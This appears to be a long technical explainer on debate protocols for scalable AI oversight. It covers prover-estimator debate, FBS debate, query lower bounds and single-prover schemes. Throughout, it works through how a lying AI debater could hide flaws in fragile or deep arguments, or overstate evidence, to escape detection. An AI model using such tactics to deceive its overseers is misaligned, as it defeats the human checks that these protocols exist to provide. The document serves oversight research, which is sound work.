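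Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for a tester. At the first, the tester sees only cases and outcomes. The second adds the predictions for those cases, the third lets the tester query the predictor about any other case, and the fourth reveals the predictor's code. Alice is at the second level, where a predictor need only be larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/δ². Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, no such polynomial bound is possible at the third and fourth levels. Bob might therefore have to be far larger to keep the same guarantee if Alice could question him freely or inspect his weights.

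### Correcting Bob until no test beats him

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist by describing a procedure that would construct them. The procedure starts from a fixed strategy for Alice and all the tests that a small circuit can compute with a few calls to her.

1. Give all 2^q possible lists of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average score on the correct lists differs by at least δ from its average score on lists drawn from Bob's current distribution.
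3. If there is no such test, stop.
4. Otherwise, add a small multiple of each list's score to its probability if the correct lists score higher on average, or subtract it if they score lower.
5. The new numbers may be negative or may not add up to 1, so replace them with the nearest valid distribution. Then return to step 2.

In the RSA example, Bob starts with 1,024 equally likely lists, so each interval has a 50% chance of containing a factor. Alice can easily beat those odds, and the first corrections move the probability towards lists with exactly one false subclaim. She can still win if she knows that such numbers are normally products of two primes with the same number of binary digits. The larger prime is then less than twice the smaller, so the smaller is above 70% of the square root and must be in one of the last three intervals. If the primes are picked at random, the smaller prime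 is in those three intervals about 12%, 35% and 53% of the time, respectively.

Once Bob's probabilities match these figures, Alice can look at the size of x. If x is close to the largest possible product, both primes must be close to their maximum, so the factor is in the last interval. Another correction to Bob's probabilities accounts for this. The procedure ends when Alice can gain a further advantage only by learning more about the factors than she can compute.

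It always ends, because each correction brings Bob's probabilities closer to the truth by some minimum amount. To measure the distance, take the squared difference between Bob's probability for each list and the correct one, add these up over all 2^q lists, and average over the debates. The distance starts below 1. A correction with step size s changes it by at most

−2sδ + s² · 2^q

With s = δ/2^q, this is a reduction of at least δ²/2^q. Step 5 can't increase the distance, because the truth is a valid distribution. The distance can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 2^q/δ² corrections. With three subclaims and δ = 0.1, the maximum is 800.

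Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order from a standard theorem about online gradient descent, a method for making repeated decisions when the loss from each one is known only afterwards. The number of corrections doesn't depend on how many questions there are or how many tests Alice could run. The resources an earlier algorithm needs for the same task grow with the logarithm of the number of possible strategies. For a neural network, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights.

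### A procedure that nobody can run

Step 2 compares Bob's distribution with the correct answers, which would take exponential work to compute. The algorithm therefore "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

It still proves that a small circuit for Bob exists, because the finished circuit needs only an ordered record of the tests that led to corrections and the direction of each correction, not the correct answers. Given a new debate, the circuit starts from equal probabilities and applies the recorded corrections one by one, running each test on all 2^q lists. The correct answers affected only which tests went into the record. In the RSA example, the record might include a test based on the size of x but wouldn't need to contain anyone's prime factors.

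### The soundness theorem

For every strategy of Alice's and every η above 0, the theorem states that Bob has a strategy with which

Alice's average payoff < (share of questions she answers correctly) / rho^(d+1) + η

A circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) can compute this strategy, where n is the length of a question in bits. Each gate may call Alice.

The first term comes from the initial reward. One of the tests is whether the draw from Bob's probability matches Alice's answer, so the draw matches her answer about as often as the correct answer does, which is the share of questions she gets right.

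In later rounds, Alice bets on the difference between M, the aggregator's result on a list drawn from Bob's new distribution, and p, his earlier probability for the claim. Replacing the drawn list with the correct one changes her average payoff by less than δ and turns M into the correct answer, so she is then betting on whether p is above or below the correct answer. But p came from Bob's distribution in the previous round, which was also indistinguishable from the truth, so this bet earns her less than δ. Her gains over the whole debate add up to about 2d times δ, and Bob can keep them below η by making δ about η/(2d).

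The size of the circuit follows from the construction:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2^q · d²/η² | The number of corrections when δ is about η/2d |
| 2^q | The lists of answers to score in each correction |
| 2^q | The probabilities in the joint distribution that Bob has to write out |
| q · n | The size of one test, which reads q subclaims of n bits each |

The proof doesn't use stability, and it holds whether or not anyone can answer the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Without stability, the protocol rejects correct arguments along with false ones, which is safer than accepting both.

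Rejection here means that Alice gets a low average reward in training, but she can still give an answer. In a field where every argument is fragile, she may get almost no reward whether she is honest or not, so training gives her little reason to be honest and her answers may be wrong. Developers would have to notice the low reward and stop relying on her in that field.

### What the guarantee costs Bob

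The factor 2^(3q) rises steeply with the width of the tree. It is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 papers in the running example. A wide vote would therefore have to be split into several levels of narrow votes, and each extra level multiplies the errors again.

Deeper debates also require a larger circuit for Bob. The equilibrium theorem needs η to be as small as ε/rho^(d+1), so the circuit's size grows with rho^(2d+2)/ε². For ten levels of three-way majority votes with every subclaim true, rho is 1.5. If ε is 1%, the formula gives about 10^13, leaving out n and the constants hidden in the O. The whole tree has only 59,049 leaves, so the debaters could answer all of them with far less work.

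For large trees, Bob's circuit can be smaller than the tree only if rho is below the square root of q. A majority of three meets this condition when all three subclaims are true (rho is 1.5 and the square root of q is 1.73), but not when only two are true (rho is 2). A vote of nine with every subclaim true meets it easily (rho is 1.8 and the square root of q is 3), but 2^(3q) is then 134 million. Bob's effort is "comparable" to Alice's only in the usual complexity-theory sense that it grows polynomially if the width is fixed and the depth is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Human effort stays small in any case, at one answer per debate.

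These figures are upper limits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob's circuit could be. A closely related result suggests that the exponential dependence on q will be hard to avoid. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) studies how to imitate a hidden string of l bits so that a given family of tests can't distinguish the imitation from the original. It gives a simulator larger than the tests by a factor of about 2^l/δ², and proves that no method can do much better if it uses the tests only as black boxes and meets a mild further restriction. If the same holds for Bob's q answers, a better proof might reduce 2^(3q) to about 2^q, but not to a polynomial.

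*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) offers some hope that Bob could be smaller than Alice. It shows that every randomised function with a yes-or-no output has an efficient imitation that withstands even polynomially larger tests. But the proof is for a fixed δ, such as 0.01, and a debate needs a δ that shrinks with every level. With a rho of 4, a depth of 3 and an ε of 1%, η is already 1/25,600.

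### An average against one particular Alice

The soundness bound applies to the average over a distribution of questions. Suppose Bob gives the ninth interval a 35% chance of containing the factor, and Alice always picks that interval and bets that it doesn't. On a number whose factor is in the tenth interval, she gains 0.35 every time, however often they repeat the debate. She loses 0.65 on numbers whose factor is in the ninth, so her average is zero only over a mixture of the two kinds. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any single important question. It also allows all of Alice's wrong answers to concern the same topic, and doesn't cover questions drawn from a different distribution after training.

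Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average-case analysis is necessary for results of this kind, but they haven't proved it. In FBS debate, Li and colleagues give a guarantee for each question separately.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The corrections can protect him against a whole family of tests at once, but his probabilities are reliable only on average over the subclaims that come up in each round. Alice's strategy determines which subclaims those are. If she learns to split claims differently, she may reach subclaims on which his old probabilities are poor, and he then needs new corrections.

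A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". The theorem provides this guarantee by letting Bob's circuit call Alice. In practice, the two debaters could be similar models, with Bob able to see Alice's reasoning or context. Irving didn't expect the result to hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

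Even with equal models, the theorem shows only that a good Bob exists. The proof finds him by comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, while training has to find him from the payoffs of individual debates. These payoffs contain some of the same information, since any error Alice can predict lowers Bob's payoff. But nobody has shown that ordinary training will reach the circuit in the proof or another that works as well.

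### Pfau's question and Barnes's reply

In the same discussion, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The July 2026 revision has the same title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

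Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked her to explain and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscation should threaten only completeness, in which case the result could still be significant news to most others who knew about the problem. Or she might think the existence of a small circuit for Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. In her view, prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples in her post with Christiano. An estimator could defeat the long, honest physics arguments in that post by expressing a little doubt about each step.

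Her objection does not refute the soundness theorem, but it limits the theorem's value on its own, because a protocol that never rewarded Alice would also be sound. Prover-estimator debate improves on such a protocol by rewarding an honest Alice who has a stable argument, so its advantage depends on how many true answers have stable arguments.

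## FBS debate: making the prover answer for fragile arguments

A fragile argument earns Alice little in prover-estimator debate, but nobody tests whether it is fragile. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob tests every split for fragility, and Alice loses if any split fails. They call it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, the measure that equals rho. Bob no longer has to estimate probabilities, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average.

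### The rules

All parties agree in advance on the aggregator, the depth d and a limit rho. Alice answers the original question, and then each level runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each with a 1 or a 0. The aggregator, applied to her answers, must return the answer she has already given for the current claim. Otherwise she loses.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at the answers Alice gave. If it is above rho, she loses.
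3. If the split passes, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the dual linear program. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

After d levels, the current claim is a leaf. A person answers it, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

This is the recursive protocol, except for the second step and the random pick. Barnes and Christiano's condition is that a random search would probably find a flaw in a wrong argument. The sensitivity test turns this condition into a rule that Bob can apply using only the aggregator and Alice's list of answers.

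A dishonest Bob might object to a stable split, but the judge can make him prove his objection. Bob lists sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than rho. The judge flips the answers in one block at a time, confirms that the aggregator's result changes each time, and checks that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. Bob never needs more than q blocks, because a linear program with q constraints has an optimal solution with at most q nonzero weights.

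### A vote among 99 papers

Suppose rho is 4 and Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Li and colleagues use round fractions, so in their version she has misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support.

The dual program gives equal weight to the 66 papers and no weight to the other 33. Bob therefore picks one of the 66 at random, without needing to have read any of them. If the majority fails, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one that Alice misreported. He can ignore the other 33 because errors there only raise his chance. Each supporting paper that Alice wrongly left out adds one to the true count, so she must have misreported one more of the 66 for the majority to fail.

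If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single false answer could decide the vote, and Bob would have a 2% chance of picking it. This split has a sensitivity of 50, so Bob objects and Alice loses before anyone opens a paper. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction on arguments that depend on fuzzy human judgements.

The weights matter more when the subclaims have different roles. In the earlier example, the claim needs a correct theorem and at least two sound studies out of three. Suppose Alice says that all four subclaims are true. If Bob picked each with equal probability, he would catch a false theorem 25% of the time and one of two false studies 50% of the time, so Alice would do better to lie about the theorem. With the dual weights, Bob would catch either lie 40% of the time.

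### Following the error down the tree

The same reasoning works for any aggregator. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her split passes both checks. Let z be her list of answers, g the correct list, and B the set of subclaims on which they differ.

1. The aggregator returns her wrong answer from z and the correct answer from g, so the lists must differ somewhere and B can't be empty.
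2. Flipping the answers in B turns z into g and changes the aggregator's result. B is therefore a sensitive block at z.
3. The dual weights add up to at least 1 in every sensitive block, including B. Bob doesn't know which subclaims are in B, but he doesn't need to.
4. All the weights together add up to at most rho, because the split passed the test. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/rho.

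If he does, Alice's answer to the new current claim is also wrong, and the argument applies again one level down. It holds whatever happened at earlier levels, so Alice gains nothing by adapting her splits to Bob's picks. The probabilities multiply, and after d levels the debate reaches a leaf that she has answered wrongly with probability at least

(1/rho)^d = rho^−d

A split that fails a check only makes her lose sooner.

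A single round closely resembles the randomised checker from query complexity, which Scott Aaronson introduced in *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (2008). Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan built such a checker from the dual weights in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). It checks each entry independently, with probability equal to the entry's weight, and detects a wrong outcome at least 63% of the time. It would check about four of the 66 papers on average. In a debate, every subclaim Bob checks opens another debate below it, so he follows one branch and relies on repeating the whole run.

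### From one run to a verdict

With a rho of 4 and a depth of 3, the protocol guarantees only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. A lying prover may therefore win 98% of runs, so a single verdict is weak evidence of whether the prover is right.

Repetition helps because an honest Alice never loses, provided that she can answer every subclaim and all her splits pass the test. The judge can therefore reject her answer after one loss in any number of runs. The chance that a liar survives N runs is at most

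(1 − rho^−d)^N ≤ e^(−N/rho^d)

The judge needs N = c · rho^d · ln n runs to bring this down to 1/n^c, where n is the length of the question and c is any constant. This is the O(rho^d log n) in Li and colleagues' result. In the running example, 293 runs are enough for a 99% chance of catching a lie.

These runs use 293 human answers, compared with 970,299 for the ideal computation. Alice gives 297 answers in each run, or about 87,000 across all the runs if she never reuses one. In general, the time an honest Alice needs for one run is proportional to d × (the time to make a split + q × the time to answer a subclaim).

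In prover-estimator debate, repeating a debate on the same question may only repeat Bob's mistake. In FBS debate, Bob's chance of catching a lie comes from his own random picks, so he gets a new chance in each run. This only requires that Alice commits to her answers before he picks and can't predict what he will pick.

The payoffs are also less noisy than in prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice wins every run, so a single loss is evidence that she lied. A dishonest Alice loses at least once every 64 runs on average. Because her losses can be this rare, developers still have to give each one enough weight, for example by rewarding Alice only if she wins every run in a batch.

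The majority vote is a convenient illustration, but its simplest form doesn't need a debate. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, tested a related protocol on majority votes over as many as 67 million outputs of an image classifier. The verifier checked about 76 of them, but Guan and colleagues point out that it could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random samples without a prover.

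Alice is useful when nobody can judge a paper in one step. Without her answers, a judge would have to estimate the verdict on each sampled paper by sampling its subclaims, then estimate each of those the same way, and so on. If every vote in the tree splits 66–33, sampling 25 subclaims at each level is right about 97% of the time but requires 25^3 = 15,625 human answers.

### Why the depth limit matters too

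Alice falsely argues that RSA-2048 is prime, using an AND of claims about ten intervals. Her argument has a sensitivity of 10 at the answers she gives. If the sensitivity limit is 4, Bob objects at the first split and wins without knowing anything about the factors.

If Alice instead split the range into halves, every split would pass, because an AND of two has a sensitivity of 2. But she would need about a thousand levels to reach single numbers, and the protocol allows only d. With a rho of 4 and a depth of 3, a tree made entirely of ANDs can have at most 64 leaves, few enough for Bob to search by repeating the debate. Alice can hide a flaw among many places only by making the argument wide and fragile or by making it deep, and the protocol limits both.

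The rule is stricter than the proof requires. The proof would also work if the parties limited the product of the sensitivities along each path instead of the sensitivity of each split. With a limit of 64 on that product, Alice could defend a claim that depends on ten steps all being correct if she supported each step with two levels of votes that are five sixths in agreement (10 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 62.5). A fixed limit of 4 per split rules out the same argument at its first split.

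### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols reward an honest Alice for stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer. They differ in the following ways.

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the branch | Alice, after seeing Bob's probabilities | Bob, at random |
| Guarantee against a lying Alice | On average over a distribution of questions | On every question |
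| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg: Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it | Dominant strategy: honesty is best whatever the opponent does |
| Where stability applies | At the correct answers, and nobody tests it | At Alice's claimed answers, and Bob tests every split |
| What Alice computes | A split, a bet and a choice of branch at each level | A split and q answers at each level |
| What Bob computes | Probabilities for 2^q lists of answers that Alice can't tell from the truth | A linear program with q weights and up to 2^q − 1 constraints |
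| Debates needed | About rho^d for a training signal | About rho^d log n to catch a lie on a given question |

Whether the protocol measures stability at Alice's claimed answers or at the correct ones matters only when she lies, because the two are the same when she is honest. The RSA-2048 argument would pass a test at the correct answers, since rho is only 1 there. Bob would also need to know the correct answers to run that test.

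Bob can use the same picking rule against every version of Alice, whereas in the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues he has to adapt to each one.

Calling Bob's strategy "dominant" slightly overstates it. The picking rule almost always defeats a liar over enough runs, but if Bob knows which subclaim is false, he would do better to choose it directly. rho^−d is the minimum he can reach when he knows nothing about which subclaim is false.

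### What Bob has to compute

Bob's linear program has one constraint for each sensitive block. With ten subclaims there are at most 1,023 constraints, which a computer can handle easily. In the 66–33 vote, every set of 17 papers from the 66 is a sensitive block, and there are about 2.5 × 10^15 such sets. Bob doesn't need to solve the program in this case, because a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is known to be optimal.

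Other aggregators may have no such shortcut. If the aggregator is an arbitrary logical formula, even deciding whether any set of flips would change its result can be NP-hard. Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable, which is reasonable for the simple aggregators they have in mind, but their theorems give a running time only for Alice. The parties can avoid the difficulty by agreeing on an aggregator whose sensitivity is easy to calculate. Bob can also use approximate weights, since any weights that sum to at least 1 in every sensitive block and at most rho in total give him the same guarantee.

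Bob doesn't need to be a capable AI model, because an ordinary program could solve the linear program and make the random picks. This weakens an objection from Chen and colleagues, who point out that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. FBS debate needs a trustworthy procedure for picking branches, but not a second model that can produce the answer or will argue for it.

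### True arguments that lose

Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption. Alice gives the right answer, and she knows and correctly reports the status of every paper, but she still loses as soon as Bob objects.

Raising the limit would let her argument through but require more runs, because a limit of 50 at every level would make rho^d equal to 125,000. A budget for the whole path would require fewer. With one 50–49 vote at the top and a sensitivity of 4 at each of the two levels below, the product is 800, and about 3,700 runs would catch a liar 99% of the time.

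The rule can also tempt Alice to exaggerate. If she falsely adds 16 papers to the 50, her split passes. Bob has a 24% chance of picking one of the 16, and even then he may miss the error at either of the two lower levels. She can therefore win about 98% of single runs, whereas she would win none by reporting honestly. She could defend the wrong answer almost as successfully by claiming that only 33 papers support the assumption. On close questions like this one, training on single runs would reward her for overstating the evidence and give her little reason to prefer the right answer.

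Enough repetition removes the benefit, since 293 runs would expose either exaggeration about 99% of the time. But Alice still gains nothing by being honest on such a question, so Li and colleagues' claim that honesty is a dominant strategy holds only where she has a stable argument to give. Where she doesn't, developers can at least see why she lost, because an objection to a fragile split is recorded differently from a wrong answer at a leaf. Frequent objections in some field would suggest that her answers there need another kind of check.

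## Whether the stability requirement can be avoided

FBS debate rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, and needs about rho^d runs for the stable arguments it accepts. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions. A protocol that avoided the stability requirement would have to use something their proof does not cover.

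### A lower limit on the number of questions

In the proof, the checking side has almost every advantage. Bob is honest and works with the judge, so the two are treated as a single checker. They see the whole decomposition tree, can talk to Alice for as long as they like, and can choose each question based on the earlier answers. The only resource counted is the number of questions Bob and the judge together ask the human-judgement oracle.

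Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least rho at the correct answers, and that every leaf asks a different question. For any checker that asks m questions, there is then a second set of human answers that reverses the result at the top of the tree but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/rho^d. A checker that must be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

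m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · rho^d

In the running example, with 66–33 votes throughout, rho^d is about 59. A checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 58 human answers, and FBS debate uses 293. At a fixed level of confidence, FBS debate uses about five times this minimum, however large the tree is.

The proof constructs the second set of answers as follows:

1. Run the checker with the original answers and record how likely it is to ask about each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most m.
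2. Call a set of leaves decisive if flipping all its answers reverses the result at the top. Because every split is sensitive, there is a way to pick a decisive set at random so that no leaf belongs to it with probability above 1/rho^d.
3. For a set picked this way, the checker's probabilities for the leaves in it add up to at most m/rho^d on average. At least one decisive set has a total no higher than that.
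4. Flip every answer in that set. The result at the top is now different, but the checker sees a difference only if it asks about one of those leaves.

In a single 66–33 vote, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a decisive set. If someone picks the 17 at random, each supporting paper has a 26% chance of being picked. A checker that reads two papers therefore finds a changed one at most 52% of the time. When it finds none, it sees what it would see if the majority were real.

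The bound applies only to the tree under debate, so the same question may have a more stable decomposition that takes less work to check. But the bound doesn't depend on factoring or any other problem being hard, because it is a bound on the number of questions, not computing steps.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether stability is the right notion for debate or whether a better one exists. Li and colleagues largely settle this for protocols that treat people as a black box, showing that the same quantity, rho^d, determines both how many questions are enough and how many are necessary.

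### Why a judge can still read only a few bits

The bound seems to conflict with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge can decide very hard problems after reading very little. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to reach the right verdict. The problems for which this number grows at most logarithmically with the question's length, n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with extra advice that can depend only on the question's length.

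To achieve this, they apply the full-transcript check to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the computation the judge would normally carry out on the transcript, and the judge reads little more than Bob's pointer to an error. The pointer's length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The judge can't read much less than this. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^b places across all possible debates. If every bit of an n-bit question matters, b must therefore be at least log n, and letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

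These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the running example, Bob needs only twenty bits to point to any of the 970,299 leaves, and with unlimited power he knows which one is wrong. A limited Bob has to find it first, and Li and colleagues count the questions he asks while looking. Bob also has to search in doubly-efficient debate, where one human answer is enough only because he checks the whole tree. Both results hold because stability limits the work of finding a flaw, not the work of pointing to it.

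Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the computation includes questions to people.

### Why human judgement counts as a black box

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is because the judges are people, and nobody can write a person's judgement down as a circuit for the protocol to analyse.

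This requirement rules out some of the most powerful methods in complexity theory. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE. Its proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, so "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These polynomials match the logical operations when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier can expose a false claim about a polynomial by testing it at a random point.

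The method fails when the formula contains a human judgement. Suppose one step is to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, and a string of zeros and ones encodes that question. At a random point, the string would instead contain numbers such as 17 and 5,203, which don't encode a question anyone could answer. The 2018 debate theorem avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge works internally. In this sense, having a second debater compensates for not being able to use the algebra.

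The requirement is a rule of thumb. If a program can do the judging, as with a machine-checked proof, the judge has code and the algebraic methods can be used. Even a result that relativises may be of little use in practice, because an oracle for human judgement represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of a machine's intuition.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen and colleagues want to avoid relying on two well-matched debaters, so they ask whether a single prover could be enough even with a black-box judge.

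The stability requirement cannot be avoided for computations in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies the random oracle model, in which the oracle gives each question a random answer that never changes. In this model, cryptographic proofs let a verifier check the result of an ordinary computation of t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t. The paper proves that checking this quickly is impossible in general when the computation itself queries the oracle, because for some computations of t steps, the number of queries the verifier needs grows in proportion to t. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if cheating provers have limited computing power.

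These computations are unstable because a single changed answer can reverse the result. A verifier who asks far fewer than t questions will probably miss that answer. The same difficulty arises in Li and colleagues' bound when rho is about t.

Chen and colleagues therefore limit their protocols to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if, on every input, its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, those questions are recalculated, and only the answers changed directly count toward ε.

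Their simplest protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the computation return "yes". This proof can use the algebraic methods, because the oracle's answers are now ordinary data.
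3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

False answers can't change the result unless they make up more than a share ε of all answers, and in that case the random check misses all of them at most 14% of the time. A computation that tolerates 5% of its answers being wrong therefore needs only 40 human answers, whether it contains a thousand judgements or a million. This protocol is secure against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Security against provers with unlimited computing power takes about a/ε human answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where a is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers.

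### Robustness is a stricter form of stability

If a computation with ℓ answers is ε-robust, every set of answers that can reverse its result contains more than εℓ answers. If each answer has a dual weight of 1/(εℓ), every such set has a total weight above 1, which is enough to satisfy the dual constraints. The weights of all ℓ answers sum to 1/ε, so rho for the whole computation is at most 1/ε.

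The reverse is not true. Suppose a claim holds if one theorem is correct and most of 999 studies support the claim. Suppose also that the theorem is correct and all the studies support the claim. The theorem needs a dual weight of 1 and each study needs 1/500, so rho is about 3. But a mistake about the theorem alone reverses the result, so ε must be below 1/1,000, and the random check would need more than 2,000 questions when there are only 1,000 to ask. In FBS debate, Bob avoids this large number of questions by picking the theorem about a third of the time.

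The table compares three protocols on the running example, assuming that every vote splits 66–33, the human answers are exact, and the judge wants at least a 99% chance of catching a lie.

| Protocol | Human answers | Answers Alice must supply | What has to be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 970,299 | Nothing, but Bob must check every answer |
| Single prover | about 910 | 970,299 | The result, against changes to 0.5% of all the answers |
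| FBS debate | 293 | about 87,000 | Every split, with a sensitivity of at most 4 |

A liar in the single-prover protocol has to falsify at least 17^3 = 4,913 leaves, or about 0.5%. The verifier needs more human answers than in FBS debate because it picks from all the leaves, including those under papers that Alice doesn't count as support. Alice also has to work through the whole computation, as in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues add that the single-prover protocol needs an explicit circuit fixed at the start, whereas a debate tree can grow as the debaters argue.

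Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless individuals, but it doesn't help against a lying prover when an argument depends on every step. Suppose 1,000 steps must all be correct, and 11 people judge each one. The prover can change the result of one step by misreporting six of its 11 answers. That is six answers out of 11,000, or about one in 1,800, compared with one in 1,000 when one person judges each step, so the verifier needs more checks. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

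### Structure in human judgement

The lower bound compares two sets of human answers, and perhaps no person could give the second. In the 66–33 vote, the second set reverses the verdicts on 17 papers and leaves everything else the checker could ask about unchanged. Real judgements are connected, so someone who changes their mind about one study's statistical method would probably change it about other studies that use the same method. If Bob could rely on such connections, a single question might reveal errors in many leaves.

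Chen and colleagues show how much a connection between answers can achieve in an extreme case. Suppose the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). The verifier may query it at any element. The prover encodes all its questions to the oracle in a polynomial G and all the answers in a polynomial F. It commits to both and proves that the computation returns "yes" with those answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and uses one oracle query to check that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u).

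A single false answer makes F the wrong polynomial, which differs from the right one at almost every point. A false list therefore almost always fails, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, the probability that one passes is at most about 3 × 10^−31.

This works for a database, because a standard method extends any database to a polynomial of this kind. It doesn't work for people, because G(u) would almost never encode a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles a simple machine-learning model could learn. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they don't rule out a weaker assumption that would still help.

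Developers could also train a model to imitate people's answers. The model has code, so a cryptographic proof could show what it answered. But the proof would not show that people agree with those answers, which is what debate needs human judgement for.

### What Bob knows and Alice doesn't

Li and colleagues' bound assumes that Bob can learn about the answers only by asking. But a trained model can already predict fairly well how people will answer many questions. If Bob can pick a false subclaim half the time at each of three levels, he catches a lie in one run out of eight instead of one in 64. He then needs only 35 runs, compared with 293 in FBS debate.

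Bob could use this knowledge without giving up his guarantee. If he follows his own judgement in half the runs and the random rule in the other half, 64 runs are enough when his judgement is that good. If his judgement is useless, he needs 588 runs, about twice as many as before. Splitting the runs this way can reduce the number needed to check a stable argument, but Bob still can't safely accept a fragile one, because a dishonest Alice can choose one whose flaw he has no idea how to find.

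UK AISI suggests bringing counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate, where Bob can currently express his knowledge only as probabilities. It is an open problem whether this can be done without letting obfuscated arguments back in.

Another possibility is to exploit what Alice can't do. The proof of the lower bound assumes that she can give the same replies after the human answers change as she gave before, but a real Alice who is lying may be unable to answer follow-up questions that an honest one could. Bob's test with a product of two primes that he chose himself relies on this difference, and Li and colleagues mention Alice's limits as a possible way past their bound. Limiting her computing power is not enough by itself, since Barbara and colleagues' result holds even for limited provers, and hiding a flaw takes little effort, as in the debate about RSA-2048.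 Nobody has yet developed a general protocol that exploits Alice's limits.

### Learning instead of computing

Lechner and colleagues expect AI systems to do better than people mostly because they have learned facts about the world that people haven't, rather than because they have more computing power. If that is right, arguments whose flaws are computationally hard to find may be less important than the theory assumes, and Bob may often recognise a flaw from experience. But Lechner and colleagues don't prove that learning can replace stability. Their theorems are about how debaters learn a judge's standards from verdicts alone, and they show that this kind of learning has its own weaknesses.

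One weakness is how training scores the debaters. Suppose each debater tries to minimise the number of debates it would lose in the worst case. A proposer who is right can always win, so in the worst case the responder loses every debate and all its strategies score the same. In one example, this can leave the proposer wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, however long training lasts. If the responder's score leaves out rounds that no responder could have won, the average number of wrong answers in that example is at most 1.5 over the whole of training.

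Wrong verdicts are a more serious problem. Suppose even the best cooperating debaters may have to make D mistakes before they learn a judge's standards from correct verdicts. If k of the verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can rise to the order of kD. A randomised method keeps the average to at most 16kD. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each attempt, k wrong answers lead to roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. With D = 10 and k = 100, debaters might make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, compared with around 140 for an ordinary learner on a problem of similar difficulty, ignoring constants in both cases.

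### Asking for honesty instead of correctness

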